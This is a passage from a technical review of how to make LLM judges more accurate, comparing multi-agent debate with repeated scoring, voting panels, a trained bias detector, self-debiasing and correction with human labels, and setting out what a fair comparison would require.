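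These gains are much larger than those Sunkavalli and Yang, Hou and Yang found from repetition, probably because the test counts every tie as a mistake. GPT-5.4 gave tied top scores on 20.4% of questions when it scored each answer once, and on 4.5% when eight scores were averaged. If each tie had been between the correct answer and one other, breaking ties at random would have raised accuracy to about 82% with one score and 84% with eight. Some ties would have left out the correct answer or involved more than two answers, so random tie-breaking would help somewhat less than this. Even so, much of the benefit of averaging may come from averages having decimal places, which makes ties less likely. Lail and Markham also turned off the models' private reasoning and used a setting that makes outputs vary more, which gives averaging more noise to remove.

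They describe the gains as noise control rather than new judgment. Their experiments didn't measure length, style or position bias, and didn't include debate. Repetition is therefore a useful baseline for a debate system's accuracy, but it is unlikely to correct a consistent bias.

They also tried to save money by using a cheap judge first and a stronger one only when the cheap judge's scores varied a lot. This reached 74.9% at 1.6 times the baseline cost, while averaging eight scores from the cheap judge reached 79.2% at 1.2 times. Variation was a weak sign of error. Given one right and one wrong judgment, variation would identify the wrong one only about 60% of the time. A system that debates only the answers whose scores vary would have the same problem.

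### Voting without discussion

A panel of different models can cancel biases that point in opposite directions, such as one judge's harshness and another's leniency. The judges can work at the same time, and none can talk another out of a correct verdict.

Question-answering experiments suggest that debate does not reliably beat simpler methods. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-LLM-Agents Debate*, tested five debate systems on nine benchmarks and found that they did not consistently outperform simpler single-model methods, even when the debates used more computation. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, note that ordinary debate often does worse than a majority vote, even though it uses more computation. They point to a theoretical result that if the agents are alike and give each other's views equal weight, debate doesn't change how many of them are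 right on average.

A simple example shows why voting can be more accurate than debate. Suppose two of three agents are right, so an immediate vote gives the right answer. If the agents first hold a discussion in which each adopts one of their three answers at random, two agents are still right on average, but the majority is right only 74% of the time. If only one agent was right at first, the majority becomes right 26% of the time. So if the first majority is right in 80% of split cases, voting immediately is 80% accurate in those cases, and voting after the discussion is only about 64% accurate. Debate justifies its extra computation only if it moves agents towards right answers more often than wrong ones. Zhu and colleagues argue that this requires more varied starting views and reliable statements of confidence.

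The judges in a panel can still share a bias. *UDA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) goes further than voting by adjusting each judge's ratings to bring the panel closer to a consensus. The method needs no human labels. It trains a small neural network to increase agreement between the judges by changing how much each comparison affects their ratings. This reduced the spread of their ratings by up to 63.4% and improved their average correlation with human judgments by 24.7%. However, if most of a panel prefers markdown, as four of Soumik's five judges clearly did, the consensus will be biased toward it too.

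### A trained bias detector

The Reasoning-based Bias Detector is a separate model that checks a judge's verdict for bias. Yang, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Any Large Language Model Can Be a Reliable Judge*, trained it on about 1,670 explanations, written by a stronger model, of why a verdict was or wasn't biased. If the detector finds bias, it sends its explanation to the judge, which decides again. The two models can repeat this until the detector finds no bias. The process resembles a debate with a specialist critic and no defender.

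With the 8-billion-parameter version, the accuracy of eight judges rose by an average of 37.2 points on a test of length bias, 9.9 on a test with a false claim about what most people prefer, and 8.5 on a test that gave the right answers a sad or frustrated tone. Consistency after swapping rose by 7.2 points. The detector's explanation raised accuracy more than its warning did. On the length test, GPT-4o's accuracy was 71.6% without the detector, 76.4% when given only whether the detector had found bias, and 91.2% when also given the explanation. The detector adds about 6.6 seconds and $0.0024 per verdict, a small fraction of the cost of a CourtEval debate.

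The length result probably overstates the detector's usefulness. In that test, the right answer was always a bare number and the wrong one a long piece of mathematics, and the training examples had the same design. A detector could therefore do well by objecting whenever the judge chose the longer answer. This detector did learn something more general, because it also raised Claude 3.5 Haiku's accuracy on factual questions from 71.2% to 79.6%, but that 8.4-point gain was much smaller than the 64.4-point gain on the mathematics test.

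### Warning the judge, or asking it to check itself

Two other remedies need no training. One warns the judge about a particular bias before it reads the answers. The other, called self-debiasing, asks the judge to check its first verdict for that bias and then decide again. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares both with the trained detector on three recent models and seven biases. The table shows accuracy for length and fake-citation bias, and consistency after swapping the answers for order bias.

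| Bias and judge | No remedy | Warning | Trained detector | Self-debiasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length, Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.0% | 95.2% | 97.8% | 98.6% |
| Length, Gemma 4 26B | 76.4% | 75.4% | 89.4% | 91.6% |
| Order, Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.4% | 85.6% | 82.0% | 91.8% |
| Order, Gemma 4 26B | 83.7% | 86.4% | 60.4% | 87.8% |
| Fake citations, Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.8% | 90.6% | 81.2% | 84.4% |
| Fake citations, Gemma 4 26B | 51.0% | 74.8% | 61.8% | 65.6% |

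Self-debiasing improved results for 20 of the 21 combinations of model and bias. Warnings improved results for 13 and slightly worsened them for 7, but they worked best against fake citations. When Claude reviewed its own verdicts, it often identified a citation as made up but still called the verdict unbiased. Self-review fixed 26% of its mistakes, compared with 58% for the warning.

The detector did worse than no remedy in five of nine cases with biases it hadn't seen in training. It also made all three models less consistent when the order of the answers was swapped, although it had been trained on position bias. A detector trained on the mistakes of older judges may therefore need retraining for newer ones.

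Yin and colleagues also tried self-debiasing with a prompt that didn't name the bias, which is closer to ordinary use. They consider this nearly as effective as naming it, but the results vary. For Claude, the general prompt worked at least as well against position bias, but it gained only 0.8 points against length bias, compared with 4.6 when the prompt named the bias.

In all these tests except the one for order, the irrelevant feature always favours the wrong answer, so a judge that rejected every answer with citations would get a perfect score on the citation test. The tests therefore can't show whether a remedy removes a bias or reverses it. A reversed bias would cause errors in ordinary use, where some citations are real and some long answers are better.

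Self-debiasing is an alternative to evaluator-defender debate that also challenges a verdict and asks the judge to reconsider. It needs about two extra calls, while CourtEval's four rounds need about 11. Whether the judge criticises its own verdict or another model's doesn't seem to matter much. When Yin and colleagues told Claude that its own verdict came from another model, the results changed by at most 0.8 points. They didn't compare self-debiasing with a debate, so it's unclear whether a separate critic and a defender would add anything.

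### Correcting scores with human labels

A small set of human scores can correct a judge that is consistently too harsh or too lenient, which debate has no obvious way to do. Suppose people score a random sample of 100 essays that the judge has also scored. If the judge's scores are 189 points too low on average, like those of the most severe of Sunkavalli's judges, adding 189 points to all of them removes the average error. If the individual errors have a standard deviation of 150 points, the correction estimated from this sample will be within about 30 points of the right one 95% of the time.

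A similar correction works for pass rates. If a judge passes 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, and its overall pass rate is 82%, the true share of right answers is

(0.82 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.90.

Labelling 100 comparisons would take about 12 hours at the 7.3 minutes per comparison that Feng and colleagues measured. That time doesn't grow with the number of answers the judge later scores, whereas a debate has to be run for each one. Correcting scores by adding a constant doesn't change the ranking, so it can't help a judge that favours one answer for its formatting. The correction may also stop working when the judge model or the type of answer changes.

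Human-scored examples can also go into the judge's prompt. In Keramati, Zhou and colleagues' experiments, such examples helped much more than debate on one set of essays and about as much on the other. Lail and Markham found almost no benefit from adding a scored example when they were already averaging eight scores. But an AI judge had scored their example, and their test depended only on which answer ranked first, so correcting the judge's harshness would have made little difference.

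### What a fair test would require

A fair comparison first requires an equal budget. If a single judgment uses a twelfth of CourtEval's tokens, and the provider charges for repeated input only once, the price of one CourtEval score would buy about 31 scores from a single judge. Spending it all on repetition would be wasteful, because most of the benefit comes from the first few scores. A stronger baseline would be a single judge that uses a good rubric, reasons step by step, checks its own verdict and averages a few scores. When comparing two answers, it would also judge them in both orders. The budget should include the tokens used for private reasoning and for each rereading of the transcript.

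The same judge should then score the same answers alone, with a critic, with a critic and a defender, and with a critic and a neutral reviewer. The scoring instructions should stay the same, because Burleigh's experiment showed that a better prompt can help as much as a debate.

The results should include signed error as well as correlation, and the test should contain cases where the suspicious feature is justified. Soumik's padded and cut-off answers are a good model. If debate reduces length bias, the judge should prefer padded answers less often while still recognizing complete ones. When the judge compares two answers, the test should also swap their order and, in a second debate, the speaking order.

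Existing studies each meet some of these requirements:

| Study | Same judge with and without debate | Direction of errors | Swapped answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CourtEval | Partly, using a separate system with only a critic | No | One answer only |
| D3 | Partly, but the jury is a confounder | No | Yes |
| Ma and colleagues | Yes, but the judge defends its own verdict | No | Yes |
| Song and colleagues | Yes, but two judges average their scores | Yes | One answer only |
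| MADRAG | Yes, but the defender is never removed alone | Yes | One answer only |
| Elasky and colleagues | Yes, with the critic and the defence also tested separately | Yes, as false passes and false rejections | One answer only |

None of these six gives the single judge the same token budget as the debate. Burleigh came closer by running the single judge for as many rounds as SAMRE, but the debate still used more tokens because of the advocates' arguments. D3 shows why a comparison has to meet the requirements together. Its consistency after swapping rose from 81.7% with one juror to 94.8% with five jurors who had personas, but voting could explain much of that increase.

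The test also has to be large enough. Soumik calculates that a test with 400 pairs can reliably detect a difference of about 4 to 5 points. The required number of pairs grows with the inverse square of the difference. Detecting a 2-point gain would therefore take roughly 2,000 pairs, and detecting SAMRE's 1.2-point lead over MORE would take more than 5,000.

Finally, the models should be current, because a better judge may need less help. CourtEval and D3 mostly used GPT-4o, GPT-4-Turbo and models of similar age. Elasky and colleagues used much newer ones and found that a stronger judge removed most of debate's lead over consultancy on code. A team that uses debate would therefore need to repeat the comparison whenever it changes the judge.
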